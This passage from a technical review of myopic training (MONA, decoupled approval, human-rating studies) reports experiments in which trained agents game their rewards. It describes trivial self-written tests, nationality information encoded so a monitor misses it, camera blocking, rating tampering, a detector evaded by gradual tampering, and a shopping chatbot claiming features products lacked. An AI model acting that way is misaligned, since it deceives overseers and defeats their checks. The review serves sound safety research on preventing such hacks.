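The agents in the tool and household experiments still learned from the final outcome, so training would also have rewarded any way of faking that outcome. Farquhar, Varma and their co-authors tested MONA on tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, where an agent could score higher by faking the outcome. For each task, they trained one agent with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA. In the two language-model tasks, both agents received the same rewards, and their training differed only in whether a later reward could influence an earlier action.

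### Writing tests and judging loans

In the first task, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solves a short programming problem in two steps. It first writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. A fixed model scores these tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. Gemini then writes the solution, and its reward is mainly the share of its own tests that the solution passes. Farquhar and colleagues measured the solutions' actual quality with separate tests not used in training. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

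Ordinary training credits the first step, writing tests, with the rewards of the second, writing the solution, so it favours tests that are easy to pass. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was asked to sort a list of numbers. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. All ten tests were valid and correct, so they lost no marks. Leaving out the sorting also saved eight characters, which raised the reward by 0.016 because long code carried a small penalty. The MONA agent, which learned to write tests only from the test score, sorted the list. Overall, the ordinary agent earned more measured reward but did worse on the separate tests.

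In the second task, the model reviews invented loan applications. It first summarizes an application, and a monitor (another fixed model) penalizes any reference to the applicant's nationality. The model then accepts or rejects the application after reading only the summary. The reward is $+1$ if the decision matches a label in the data and $-1$ if it doesn't. The label agrees with the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and with their nationality every time. A model that ignores nationality can therefore average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, while one that uses it can reach 1.

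Farquhar and colleagues ran each method five times. The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The agent had learned to pass on information about nationality in a form that the monitor did not flag. To confirm this, they changed only the nationality in each application, which greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

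Neither result required a good approval signal. The test score ignored coverage, and the monitor checked only one narrow point. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded references to nationality, but the results were similar. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The loan experiment is therefore better evidence for the short horizon than for approval, since the MONA agent may have written acceptable summaries mostly because of that tendency.

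MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that recognizes its own tests and returns the expected answers. Agents don't always find a profitable hack under ordinary training. In another task, Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary training to make them collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding but went back to competing, as they did under MONA.

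### When the realized return is biased too

Most of the comparisons so far treated the realized return as an unbiased estimate of what the overseer cares about. Suppose instead that the measured return exceeds the intended one by $m$ on average. With $N$ returns and $N$ ratings, and the same symbols as before, the mean squared errors are

$$\text{returns: } m^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{approval: } b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{N}$$

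and they are equal when

$$N = \frac{\sigma^2 - \tau^2}{b^2 - m^2}$$

This is a new derivation, not a published result. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $\tau^2 = 0.0025$ and $b = 0.08$, returns overtake approval after about 39 episodes when $m = 0$ and after about 63 when $m = 0.05$. They never overtake it when $m$ is 0.08 or more.

For a choice between actions, only the difference in $m$ between them matters, just as with the overseer's bias. In the loan task this difference is large, and the noise is too small to hide it. Using nationality raises the average reward by 0.6, while the reward of a fair decision has a variance of $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. The gap is two standard errors wide after

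$$N = \frac{4 \times 0.84}{0.6^2} \approx 9$$

applications judged each way. More applications would only make the return favour the unfair method more reliably.

The size of $m$ also changes during training. After 300 to 400 steps of the programming task, both agents were making fewer obvious mistakes, although the ordinary agent's tests were already somewhat narrower. A developer who compared the two kinds of reward at that point might have concluded that measured returns were reliable. The ordinary agent then learned to exploit the flaw, and its measured and true scores diverged. Errors in the reward or in an overseer's judgment matter more as the agent learns to take the actions that are overrated.

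### Approval quality and the horizon in Camera Dropbox

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is small enough for exact calculation. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and can push two boxes. It should push one box into a hole in the corner, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. The agent can push a box in front of the camera to keep the episode going and earn the reward twice. The intended reward, which the agent never receives, gives $-1$ for the second box.

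Blocking the camera takes a few steps now and earns reward later. A MONA agent gets no credit for that later reward when it takes those steps. As MONA co-author David Lindner and host Daniel Filan discussed on the podcast AXRP (2025), the first steps are also unlikely to earn much approval from an overseer who doesn't understand how the hack works.

Farquhar and colleagues simulated the overseer by calculating the value function of a policy that does the task as intended, adding random errors to it, and using the result as approval. They varied the size of the errors and varied the optimization horizon from 1 step (MONA) to the full 50. With perfect approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended, and agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With worse approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew.

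The errors that the paper calls noise almost certainly act as bias. Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, which calculates the best action in each state from a fixed table of rewards. They describe adding the random errors to the value function before this calculation, which implies that they drew each entry's error only once, though they don't say so outright. An overrated state then stays overrated however often the agent visits it. If the overseer's errors were new each time, a learner could average them away and a horizon of one step would eventually be enough. The experiment therefore simulates an overseer whose errors persist in each state, even though they average to zero across all states.

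Small errors can mislead a one-step agent because the correct values of neighbouring states are close together. Moving one step towards the goal instead of one step away changes the value by only 0.02. If the errors at the two next states are independent with a standard deviation of 0.01, the better move gets the higher rating about 92 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.9, one of the levels in the experiment, that falls to about 51 per cent. (These percentages are this report's own calculations from the paper's set-up.) A longer horizon helps because the agent can account for the real reward of 1 for a box in the hole.

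A useful horizon is long enough to make up for bad approval but too short for the agent to plan the hack. Farquhar and colleagues found that such a horizon existed even with large errors. When they changed the task so that blocking the camera took up to three boxes, longer horizons became safe. But they could identify the safe horizons because they knew both the hack and the intended reward, and a developer who knew that much could correct the reward instead. Farquhar and colleagues accept that in practice the developer would have to make a cautious guess at the horizon.

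The results for long horizons are harder to interpret because the paper's formula counts approval once, after the last real reward, while its appendix describes adding approval to the reward at every step. The second method has the double-counting problem described earlier if approval is the value of the next state, but it nearly agrees with the formula if approval is the change in value.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent with no approval reward. Without it, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent trained with very inaccurate approval. Random errors in the approval may have led the second agent to states from which it could reach the hack. Inaccurate approval can therefore be less safe than no approval, even if the overseer doesn't favor the hack.

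A repeat of the main comparison used neural networks and proximal policy optimization, with accurate approval and results averaged over ten runs of each method. MONA again led to the intended behaviour and ordinary training to hacking. When MONA started from a policy that always hacked, it learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it had from scratch. This agent already knew the hack, so MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering it.

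### Approval that depends on outcomes

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried computing approval from rollouts, much as *VinePPO* computed its value estimates. A frozen model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision. The reward for that decision became the approval of the summary, and the agent still optimized only one step.

Hacking returned, as the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality. The decisions again changed when the nationality in the application was changed. With the short horizon, the agent had no reason to cooperate with its later self, but it still had a reason to influence the frozen model.

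Such approval can be an unbiased estimate of the measured reward that the frozen model would obtain. Because it tracks measured reward accurately, it also rewards the use of nationality. *VinePPO* avoided this problem because it checked final answers to mathematics problems, where a correct answer was what the researchers wanted.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

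| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rules out plans the overseer could not carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The overseer must understand why the action helps |
| A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a hack and reward it |
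| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Much the same incentives as ordinary training, except for hacks the simulator can't reproduce |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Identical to ordinary training |

They used the second construction in their main experiments and consider the frozen-model test an example of the fourth. No one has yet compared the whole range on a realistic task.

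From top to bottom, approval generally predicts the measured return more accurately but also includes more of the luck in what follows. A developer who tested each construction by how well it predicted measured returns would therefore tend to choose one near the bottom. To find out whether approval reflects the intended goal, the developer needs another check, such as the separate tests in the programming task.

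### Approval from a learned model

The overseer in Camera Dropbox started from a perfect value function, which no real overseer has. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a learned overseer instead. For each combination of time, state and action, one simple classifier predicted the probability of intended behaviour and another predicted the probability of hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

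| Training | Hacking (%) | Intended behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 7.7 |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0 | 11.9 |

Heath took the first two rows from result files that the original team had released, so they are not an independent replication. Only the last row comes from Heath's own training, which ran for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most of the settings also had only one run.

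The agent with learned approval may have avoided hacking because it had learned so little. Blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes requires more skill than pushing in one, and this agent usually managed neither. Its average true return was $-0.363$. An agent that does nothing useful for 50 steps receives $-0.5$ in step penalties, so this average is about what one would expect if the agent wandered until time ran out in nearly nine of ten episodes. Heath acknowledges that longer training could either improve performance or lead to renewed hacking.

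With so little training, the result provides almost no evidence about how accurate a learned overseer must be. A more useful experiment would use the same classifiers with a million training steps and several runs, and measure their errors on the states the trained agent visits. It would still differ from MONA's intended use, because Heath's second classifier learned from examples labeled for hacking, whereas the case for MONA is strongest when nobody can recognize the hack.

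### Approval that the agent can tamper with

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) examines the problem that a capable agent might interfere with an overseer's judgment before it reaches the learning algorithm. If an action raises the number that the algorithm receives, regardless of what the overseer thinks, even one-step training will favour that action.

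Their remedy is to choose two actions independently from the agent's policy in each state. The agent carries out the first, $a$, and the overseer rates the second, $k$. Training then changes only the probability of $k$. If the action taken adds an amount $c$ to the rating $\delta(s,k)$, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]}_{=\,0}$$

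The interference drops out in expectation for the same reason a baseline does, so it can add variance but no bias. In ordinary approval training, $a$ and $k$ are the same action, so the expectation of the product does not factor and the interference adds bias.

The proof assumes that the interference adds the same amount to every action's rating. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails, for example, if an action raises only its own ratings.

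They tested the method in a three-dimensional simulation where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores each rating, so an agent that moves the blocks changes the rating. The overseer was a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards. It did not check for tampering or punish it.

| Training | Episodes with tampering (%) | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
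| Ordinary, on rewards the agent could change | 78 | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84 | 1.2 |
| One-step approval, policy gradient | 18 | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, on rewards the agent could not change | 6 | 14.8 |

Most results are averages of two training runs. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its tampering rate is the rate of accidental tampering. Decoupling reduced the approval agent's tampering to the same rate. A second version of the method, based on learned action values, reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.

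The largest improvement came from replacing rewards with one-step approval, before any decoupling. These agents tampered when the blocks lay on their way to the apples, but they didn't seek the blocks out. It is hard to attribute all of the improvement to the short horizon, because the approval agents also benefited from an overseer that had already learned the task. The experiment provides good evidence about tampering but little about an overseer with mistaken opinions.

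The detector failed much as the loan monitor did. Before any agent trained against it, the detector caught a separate agent in every episode where that agent tampered. The agent that then trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without being stopped. A high detection rate on an earlier agent is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch an agent that learns to avoid it.

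Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder, because they must rate actions that never happen by imagining the consequences. The simulated overseer could do this easily, but a person may rate these actions less accurately than ones they watch.

### Ngo's objections to myopic training

Richard Ngo, who co-authored that study, questioned the value of myopic training in the same year. One of his objections was that the overseer has to predict an action's effects. When an agent sends an email, ordinary training can give it a reward of zero at first and a high or low reward when the reply arrives. A myopic overseer has to judge the email immediately, and may know less about its effects than the agent could have learned from experience.

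Defenders of myopic training accept this drawback, but reply that someone has to predict the consequences anyway when they take decades to appear, and that we may not be able to trust the agent to judge them by our standards. They also hope to strengthen the overseer with help from AI systems. Farquhar and colleagues did not fairly measure the drawback, because they chose tasks where the reward was badly flawed and the gaps in approval did little harm. They advise against using MONA for current systems and recommend better monitoring first.

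Another objection is that ordinary training can reproduce any incentive that approval creates. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval of each action, and define a reward by

$$R(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} M(s',a')\Big]$$

Moving the last term to the other side gives the equation that defines optimal action values for the reward $R$. An agent that maximizes total future $R$ will therefore choose the action with the highest $M$ in every state, just as a myopic agent would. Ngo argued that if both methods can lead to the same behaviour, the short horizon itself provides no safety.

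The mathematics is correct, but a developer would have to collect the approval before calculating this reward. The learning algorithm would then have to infer from the rewards what $M$ already gives directly. Defenders also argue that the two methods differ in practice because small mistakes in a reward can encourage disastrous plans, which small mistakes in approval usually can't.

Worst-case bounds don't support that last claim. If every reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the return of any policy is off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so an agent that maximizes the wrong reward loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The earlier bound for an overseer whose value estimates are off by $\varepsilon$ was almost the same, $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the argument for approval depends on which errors are likely. A flaw in the reward for the final state can make a long plan worthwhile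 even if nobody would approve of its steps. An agent that maximizes approval would follow such a plan only if the overseer overrated one step after another. This is less likely if the overseer's errors are unrelated, but it could easily happen if they all come from one mistaken belief.

Ngo also pointed out that an overseer's ratings can reintroduce long-horizon optimization. If the overseer sees a whole episode before rating its actions and is fooled by the final state, they will give high ratings to all the steps that led there, and training will reinforce the entire plan. MONA's rule against using observed consequences addresses this version of the problem. But an overseer who only predicts consequences can make the same mistake by approving actions that lead to a state they wrongly consider good.

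Finally, an agent trained myopically may still think far ahead. To choose actions that a far-sighted overseer will like, it may have to reason about distant consequences itself, and it could use that ability to pursue its own goals. Farquhar and colleagues agree that myopic training can remove only the incentive for multi-step hacks that training itself creates, and that a model may still pursue such a hack because of tendencies it acquired elsewhere. None of their experiments tests this possibility directly, since the agents' goals came only from the original model and the rewards in the task.

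### Why a low-error mixture can bring hacking back

The formula for mixing approval with returns gives more weight to returns as episodes accumulate. It minimizes error relative to the measured return, so it doesn't count flaws in that measurement as error.

Suppose an engineering project succeeds half the time, but the agent can prepare early on to rig the acceptance test, which raises the measured success rate to 0.9. The overseer doesn't recognize the preparation for what it is. They consider it a slight waste of time and rate it 0.45, compared with 0.50 for honest work. (These figures are invented.) If approval has weight $w$, the agent prefers to rig the test when

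$$(1-w) \times 0.40 > w \times 0.05$$

which is true for any $w$ below about 0.89. In the earlier example of an overseer with a bias of 0.08, the best weight on approval was 0.79 after ten episodes and 0.28 after a hundred. Either weight would make rigging the test worthwhile.

In general, if the hack adds $H$ to the measured return and lowers approval by $d$, the agent will prefer it whenever

$$w < \frac{H}{H + d}$$

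A developer who is unaware of the hack doesn't know either number. If the overseer sees nothing wrong with the preparation, $d$ is zero, and any positive weight on full returns favours the hack.

Estimating the overseer's bias separately for each action makes this worse. The overseer rates the preparation 0.45 and the measured outcomes average 0.9, so the overseer appears to underrate it by 0.45. With ten episodes, an outcome variance of 0.09 and a rating variance of 0.0025, the formula reduces the weight on approval to about 0.04 for this action, even though it is the one whose measured outcomes are wrong.

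The same problem affects methods that don't explicitly average the two numbers, such as raising $\lambda$ or lengthening the horizon. It also arises if a developer keeps the one-step agent but regularly retrains the overseer's model to predict measured outcomes. Once some of those outcomes come from rigged tests, the model will learn to approve of the preparation for rigging them, and the one-step agent will learn to carry it out.

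## Studies of people as evaluators

In most of the experiments so far, the evaluator was a program or a language model. People make errors of their own, but researchers can't measure those errors without knowing what a person's rating refers to. Someone who gives an action 4 out of 5 may mean that the step went well, that the agent's long-run prospects are good, or that the agent did better than yesterday. The same rating can be accurate in one of these senses and badly wrong in another.

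### Why human reward needs a short horizon

In one common type of experiment, a person watches an agent act and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), pointed out that earlier systems of this kind had all discounted future rewards heavily without anyone remarking on it. Their own system, TAMER, learned to predict the person's score for each action and took the action with the highest predicted score, which amounts to ignoring future rewards entirely ($\gamma = 0$). According to *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), TAMER is designed for trainers who consider an action's long-term effects when they score it. This makes it similar to the later method MONA, except that TAMER's trainer sees the action's immediate result.

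Knox and Stone tested the effect of the discount factor in two experiments. The first used scores that 19 people gave while training a TAMER agent in Mountain Car. Knox and Stone fitted a model to each person's scores, then trained new agents to maximize the predicted scores under different discount factors. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ all but one did. Yet with every model, the agents collected more predicted human reward at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$.

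Those 19 people had trained a one-step agent and may have adapted their scoring to it. In the second experiment, 42 people therefore each trained an agent that already used one of five discount factors. The agent had to cross a small maze, where the shortest route took 19 steps. All ten people with $\gamma = 0$ got their agent to the goal the full five times. Seven of eight managed this at 0.7, five of ten at 0.9, and one of seven at 1. (The paper shows these results in a chart, and the counts given here are the ones that reproduce its significance tests.)

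The success of the one-step agents suggests that people considered the later effects of actions when scoring them. An agent that considers only the next score can't find a goal 19 steps away unless the scores along the route favour actions that lead to it. In a simulation in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, TAMER did poorly when the feedback was only the immediate reward.

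Knox and Stone think the longer horizons failed because people give more reward than punishment. In earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had done so, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game. If an agent can walk in a circle and collect more reward than punishment each time, it will earn more by circling than by reaching the goal, which ends the episode. In the maze experiment, the models of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one such circle.

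This failure can be described as a bias. Suppose a trainer's scores are all 0.5 too high. A one-step agent is unaffected because the bias cancels when it compares actions. But an agent that adds up the scores without discounting gets an extra 9.5 for reaching the goal in 19 steps and an extra 150 for wandering for 300, so the same bias can ruin training over a long horizon. This problem adds to the double counting that occurs when an agent adds up far-sighted ratings. Knox and Stone limit their conclusion to tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal.

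### Ratings that change with the agent's behaviour

If people scored actions the way an ordinary reward does, the same action in the same state would get the same score however the agent had behaved before. The advantage compares an action with what the agent usually does, so scores that measured it would depend on the agent's current policy.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. "Bad" dogs walked straight across the green squares, "alright" dogs avoided them by a detour, and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route. Participants recruited online each saw one kind of dog for two rounds and rated each step from $-50$ (a mild electric shock) to $50$ (praise and treats). In the third round every dog took the detour, and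 the researchers examined how people rated its first step.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Sign of the advantage | Mean rating of the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Positive | 9.8 |
| Alright | Zero | $-18.3$ |
| Good | Negative | $-10.8$ |

The ratings clearly depended on the dog's earlier behaviour, so they weren't a fixed reward, but they didn't quite match the advantage either. An "alright" dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but its step got the lowest average rating of the three kinds of dog, though the difference from the "good" dogs was not statistically significant. People may have been comparing the dog partly with its past behaviour and partly with the best it could do. The paper doesn't say how many people took part, and the task lasted only a few steps.

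A changing standard causes trouble when a developer trains one model on ratings from different stages of training. Suppose an eastern supplier succeeds 80 per cent of the time. An overseer rates it early on, when the agent's policy succeeds only 65 per cent of the time, and gives it an accurate advantage of $+0.15$. Much later, the policy succeeds 87 per cent of the time, and the overseer gives the northern supplier, with its 90 per cent success rate, an equally accurate $+0.03$. A model fitted to both ratings will prefer the eastern supplier, although neither rating was wrong. (The figures are invented.)

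MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar effect in TAMER. They taught a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. When they rewarded it once for staying still, it moved forward. The single reward was smaller than the total it had learned to predict, so its predicted score for staying fell below its score for moving.

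Their own method, COACH, avoids this by treating each rating as an advantage at the moment the person gives it, so any positive rating makes the action more likely. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, so the method can work with an expert trainer. The test did not measure how accurate other people's ratings are.

### Preferences as judgments of advantage

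The standard method of learning a reward function from people's choices between clips assumes that they choose the clip with more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that they choose the clip with less regret. The regret of an action is how far it falls short of the best available action, assuming perfect play afterwards. It is the negative of the action's advantage under the optimal policy.

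People learned to play a delivery game in which a van crosses a grid to reach its destination, paying for each move. Fifty people then compared pairs of short clips, giving 1,812 usable preferences. The regret model predicted these better than the reward model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where random guessing gives 0.69. These losses mean that the regret model gave the choice the person made a typical probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the reward model. People's preferences therefore reflect where a clip leaves the van as well as what it earned, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

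*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the developer assumes they chose by reward. The training procedure then learns an estimate of the optimal advantage and uses it as a reward. If the estimate is exact, adding up advantages this way is harmless for any discount factor, unlike adding up values. The best action in every state scores 0 and the others score less, so the agent gains nothing by reaching one state instead of another and picks the best action each time.

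This safety depends on the best action having an estimated advantage of zero. If the estimate is $+0.02$ in a few states that form a loop, an undiscounted agent can circle forever, collecting 0.02 per step. The circling agents of 2012 failed in the same way. Knox and colleagues found that the damage depends on the highest total score available from any loop. They concluded that the developer should skip the long-horizon training and let the agent take the action with the highest estimated advantage, as a one-step agent does. Their experiments used artificial preferences generated by the regret model, so they show the consequences of assuming that model but don't test whether it describes people.

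The delivery game also leaves open whether people disregard luck, which is the most important question for approval. Nothing in the game was random, so a good decision always had a good result. When chance is involved, someone who judges decisions would disapprove of buying a lottery ticket even if it won, while someone who judges results would approve. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either way, depending on their instructions.

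Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places. Groups of ten people saw the same pairs of clips but answered different questions. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of which path people preferred moved answers only slightly towards judging decisions, and the shift was not statistically significant. Another wording was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, but it significantly moved their answers towards judging decisions. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

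Training people to calculate regret worked better, and their choices in the delivery game then followed regret more closely. When another group trained in the delivery game and then moved to a new spaceship game, the training had no measurable effect on how well regret predicted their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning both the calculation and a new game tired people out. They also found that untrained people already followed regret fairly closely. A developer therefore can't rely on instructions to keep luck out of the ratings, and it is safer to collect them before anyone knows the outcome.

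### Ratings before and after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how much people's ratings change once they learn the consequences. They first trained two versions of a shopping chatbot. One learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation showed what the customer had bought and whether it met their needs. A language model played the customer and gave all the training ratings.

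The researchers then recruited 200 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Each person took part in one of ten shopping scenarios, and ten people used each chatbot in each scenario. Participants saw a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of products with hidden features. After asking the chatbot about the products, they bought one or left the shop, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement and were allowed to return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

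| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | True benefit | Regret rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings before consequences | 3.74 | 2.65 | $-0.16$ | 64 |
| Ratings after simulated consequences | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23 |

The true benefit is $-1$ if the product fails the requirement, 0 if the person buys nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. The first chatbot often claimed that products had features they lacked. In one simulated conversation, it recommended the cheapest television for its 8K resolution, although the product data did not specify the resolution.

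People's first ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same. Their second ratings differed by more than a point, because they had at first overrated one chatbot by 1.09 points and the other hardly at all. This bias does not cancel when the two are compared. The first ratings also correlated significantly with the true benefit only for the chatbot that was hardly overrated. Training had selected for answers that raters overrated, as theory predicts.

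The later ratings were also more variable. For the first chatbot, their standard deviation rose from 0.94 to 1.55 once people knew the consequences. If we take the mean second rating as the correct value, the expected squared errors of one rating are

$$\text{before: } 1.09^2 + 0.94^2 \approx 2.07, \qquad \text{after: } 1.55^2 \approx 2.40$$

so a single early rating is slightly more accurate than a single late one. With two ratings of each kind, the figures become about 1.63 and 1.20, and the late ratings are better. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The bias-variance trade-off does appear in human ratings, but here the bias is so large that the early ratings lose their advantage almost immediately.

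That result would be too pessimistic for a well-informed overseer. Whether a television has 8K resolution is settled before the customer buys it, so the consequences revealed a hidden fact and involved no luck. An overseer with access to the product data could have given an accurate rating at once. The study measures how far an agent can mislead people who depend on it for information, not how well people predict events that nobody can yet know. The result is still a serious warning about approval rewards, because a MONA agent has the same incentive to describe its current action misleadingly.

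Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can help, as long as the agent's answer doesn't influence it. The agent then has no reason to distort what the evaluator expects. But a simulator can contain the same mistakes the evaluator makes. If the evaluator wrongly believes that the northern supplier always delivers late, and the simulator is built on the same assumption, the simulated consequences will seem to confirm that belief.

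An evaluator who sees one outcome also doesn't learn what would have happened otherwise. In another simulated conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on simulated consequences said that only a \$950 model had them, although a \$770 model did too. The customer bought the expensive one and found that it had adjustable racks. An evaluator who isn't told about the other models has no reason to object to the chatbot's answer.

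The participants spent about five minutes on the task, and the consequence was a message on a screen. They hadn't spent their own money or lived with the wrong television for a year. Real consequences might change the second rating more, or people might forget what the chatbot had told them. The design can show that the first ratings contained a large error, but not how large such errors are in long projects.

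### What averaging raters removes

Several people who rate the same action can be wrong together or separately. Write the rating of action $a$ by rater $j$ as

$$\hat q_j(a) = q(a) + c(a) + u_j(a) + \varepsilon_j$$

where $c$ is the error that all raters share, $u_j$ is rater $j$'s personal error, with variance $\omega^2$, and $\varepsilon_j$ is noise in the particular rating, with variance $\tau^2$. If the personal errors and the noise average to zero and are independent between raters, the mean squared error of the average over $R$ raters is

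$$c(a)^2 + \frac{\omega^2 + \tau^2}{R}$$

Adding raters reduces the second term, but $c$ remains in the average because every rating contains the same $c$. Disagreement between raters also reveals only the second term. Raters who share a false belief will agree on it, and their agreement will look like accuracy.

The shopping study gives a rough idea of the sizes. About a hundred people rated the first chatbot, and if we treat their ratings as independent, their average had a standard error of $0.94/\sqrt{100} \approx 0.09$. It was still 1.09 points higher than the average after the consequences. A thousand raters would have brought the standard error down to 0.03 and left the gap where it was. The spread gave no warning, because the first ratings varied slightly less for the misleading chatbot than for the honest one. (These standard deviations combine differences between people with differences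 between scenarios, so they don't measure disagreement on its own.)

A model that imitates the average rater will also learn the errors that raters share. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer by having 30 people compare two chatbots in each of ten scenarios. The language model agreed with the majority in all ten. That result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74 per cent, and even perfect agreement would show only that the model judges as most people do. These people compared the conversations without learning the consequences, so the majority could have been wrong in the same way as the first ratings.

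None of these studies measures both the bias of approval and the variance of returns on the same long task. The maze and dog tasks had no random events, and the delivery game had them only in the version with tunnels. The shopping study came closest, but it compared two ratings of a short conversation rather than a rating with a realized return.

A study that measured both would need many decisions, each with several raters and several continuations from the same point. Suppose each decision has five raters, whose personal errors and noise have a combined variance of 0.01, and ten continuations, whose outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If the shared error varies between decisions with a standard deviation of 0.08, the average rating minus the average outcome has a variance of

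$$\underbrace{0.08^2}_{\text{shared error}} + \underbrace{\frac{0.01}{5}}_{\text{raters}} + \underbrace{\frac{0.25}{10}}_{\text{outcomes}} = 0.0334$$

The researchers could estimate the last two terms from the spread among raters and among continuations, then subtract them. What remained would be the typical size of the shared error, which determines how much weight approval deserves. With about 200 decisions, this remainder would be roughly two standard errors above zero. (The figures are invented and the calculation is new. It also assumes that the measured outcome is the intended one.)

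This design needs 2,000 continuations and 1,000 human ratings. A language-model agent could produce the continuations for tasks that take it about an hour. For year-long engineering projects, the researchers would have to assume that overseers' errors on shorter tasks are a reasonable guide to their errors on these projects.
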